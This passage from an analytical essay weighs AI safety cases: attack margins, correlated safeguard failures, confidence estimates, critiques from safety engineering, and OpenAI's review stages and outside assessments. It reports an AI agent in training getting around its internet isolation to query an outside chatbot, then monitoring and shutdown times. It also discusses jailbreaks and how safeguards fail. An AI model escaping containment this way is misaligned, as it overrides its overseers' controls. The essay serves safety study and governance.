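The tested margin is also thin. The testers had a little over three times the budget in the claim, or about 1.7 bits on the cryptographers' scale. The attack on HAWK removed about 26 bits of security from its smallest version at once. A margin of 1.7 bits gives some protection against an attacker with a slightly larger budget but almost none against a better method, so the claim needs an early expiry date.

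The developer should list in advance the events that would reopen the safety case, because by the time one occurs, the developer will have customers and a reason to explain it away. The $300,000 event is deliberately outside the attack budget so that it gives early warning, just as an attack on a cipher with some rounds removed gives early warning about the full cipher.

AI policy offers some precedent for these parts. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's compliance with Californian and European law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the rules require an update if a model's capabilities change materially, and OpenAI formally reviews the framework at least every 12 months. A yearly policy review is a weaker commitment than an expiry date on a claim, because a claim without an expiry date stays in force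 if the review is late.

The second argument has to hold even if the first fails, so the experts attacked the unfiltered copy. Attacking the filtered model would have taught them little about the filter on its answers, because a poor answer might have resulted only from missing subject knowledge.

Publishing the weights would change almost every part of this claim. Attackers could run the model without the filter, so the second argument would have to rest on something outside the model, such as equally capable models already being available. The developer could no longer withdraw the model at the expiry date. The budget would also have to cover the years in which people might use the model. If the cost of training halves every two years, $30,000 will buy as much in five years as about $170,000 buys today, more than any of the testers spent.

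### When two safeguards share a weakness

Suppose the data filtering and the answer filter in this example each have a 10% chance of failing before the claim expires, and the developer will accept at most a 2% chance that both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the model passes.

Now suppose the developer used the same small language model to label dangerous text for both filters. If that model fails to recognise some kind of dangerous text, both filters may let it through. Say there is a 5% chance of a gap serious enough to defeat both. For each filter to have a 10% chance of failure overall, it must also have about a 5.3% chance of failing for its own reasons when there is no such gap. The chance that both fail is then

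0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3%. Each filter is exactly as reliable as before, but the model no longer passes. Adding a third filter trained on the same labels would lower the figure only to about 5.0%. Having different people label the data for one of the two filters, with a different method, could bring it back towards 1%.

A reviewer can check whether the data filter and the answer filter miss the same material by giving the answer filter dangerous documents that the data filter missed. If the answer filter normally catches 95% of dangerous text but only half of these documents, the two filters share a weakness, and multiplying their failure rates would understate the chance that both fail.

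### How confident can a safety case make anyone?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence in part of a real template, AISI's argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. A reviewer 95% confident in each would be only about 70% confident in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on questions about an uncertain future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

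This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. Confidence is higher when either of two arguments would be enough. If a reviewer is 80% confident in each of two independent arguments, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. A weakness shared by both arguments removes much of this gain.

Barrett and colleagues also separate the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. They compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose past forecasts of sunshine were right 19 times out of 20. The closest equivalent for AI safeguards is the track record of defences that designers reported as strong and outsiders then retested, and that record is poor. A developer can raise confidence by claiming less. The claim "the model poses no risk" is nearly impossible to support, but an upper limit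 on the probability of a given amount of damage may be defensible.

Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of a panel of experts to make the estimates repeatable. Outsiders could then rerun the process, but they could get the same wrong answer each time, since copies of one model share the same blind spots. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to produce credible numbers at all, but they still think the attempt improves a safety case because it shows which defeaters matter most. A developer can then start with those that are likely to be right, would do the most damage to the argument and take the least work to resolve.

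### Objections to the method

Feakins and colleagues come from safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases. They think AI researchers use the term without adopting enough of the method. The researchers justify safety cases by their success in industries such as nuclear power, but that justification doesn't apply if they leave out the practices behind the success. Engineers in those industries start the case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. A case written just before release can become what the field calls "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision without scrutinizing it.

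The record on safeguards strengthens this criticism. Data filtering has the best grade of the four built-in safeguards, and it is the one a developer has to choose before training. A team that starts its safety case when the model is finished can still add refusal training or unlearning, which have done worse, but it would have to train the model again to filter the data.

Other critics doubt that safety engineering suits this problem at all. An aircraft is dangerous mainly because it is complicated, and engineers can break it into parts they understand and measure how often each one fails. An attacker, unlike a bird that hits a propeller, looks for the weakest part of a safeguard and may share what they find. A failure rate measured in tests can therefore rise to nearly 100% overnight. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate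 fields, and that people have had practical difficulty moving from one to the other.

This objection is strong against safety cases built on failure rates but weaker against structured arguments in general, because a cryptographic reduction is a structured argument about an intelligent adversary. Cryptographers made such arguments work by stating what the adversary can do and encouraging other people to try to break their schemes. Developers can adopt both practices in AI safety cases, although they cannot offer similar proofs.

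Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" because researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. He would rather they collected evidence of risk. Defenders of safety cases reply that writing an argument down exposes its gaps. For example, it may force researchers to consider failures too rare to show up in testing but common enough to occur among millions of users.

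Both effects are plausible, and there is little evidence about which is larger. One proposed remedy is an opposing "risk case", but Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that method. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers", who attack the argument rather than the model. In cryptography, OCB2's faulty proof stood for 14 years even though anyone could have checked it, which suggests that such reviewers need a good reason to look hard. A developer could pay them for each serious flaw they find, as companies already do for jailbreaks.

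### Why not demand proof?

A regulator could avoid these judgements by requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are irreversible, but this would exclude every present safeguard on a general-purpose model. It would also exclude AES, and banks would be worse off without it. Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which is a much lower standard than proof.

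In the earlier example with invented numbers, a public jailbreak made successful attacks on a hosted model twenty times as frequent. A rule that demanded proof would ban the model with or without the jailbreak. It would also give the developer no reason to fix the jailbreak, even though the fix would remove 95% of the expected harm. If the benefits of the repaired model outweigh its remaining risk, the rule does more harm than good.

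The weakness of this argument is that somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. Barrett and colleagues point out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. AI developers have no such standard and decide for themselves. A company under pressure to release could then call almost any risk acceptable, so someone outside the company should set the limit before the tests begin.

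### How OpenAI reviews its models and safeguards

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still writing a framework for them.

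OpenAI published more about its reviews on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages: research in a closed environment, use by employees, and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The most capable models also go to outside testers before release.

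Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. In August 2026, OpenAI called the original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

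The board's committee has used its influence at least occasionally. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring. This testimony is better evidence than an organisation chart, but it does not show what the committee found or whether the delays led to stronger safeguards.

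OpenAI has published unusually specific figures on how quickly it notices and responds to failures. On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay came after a person had started checking, and the new control shortens only the time between the order and the stop. Because the incident involved a model escaping its containment, it is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice a customer using a secret jailbreak.

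OpenAI also promises to investigate any breach of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If people disagree, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision.

The process is weakest on independent review. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR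 that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo and OpenAI therefore disagreed about the scope after the work had been announced. A safety case that cites such an assessment should state which parts of the design the assessors could examine, because their failure to find a flaw is evidence only about those parts.

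Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Cryptographers often allow such a delay too, and it is reasonable for a hosted model that the developer can repair. But the delay should have a fixed limit, and the safety case should not count as valid while a known flaw is unfixed.
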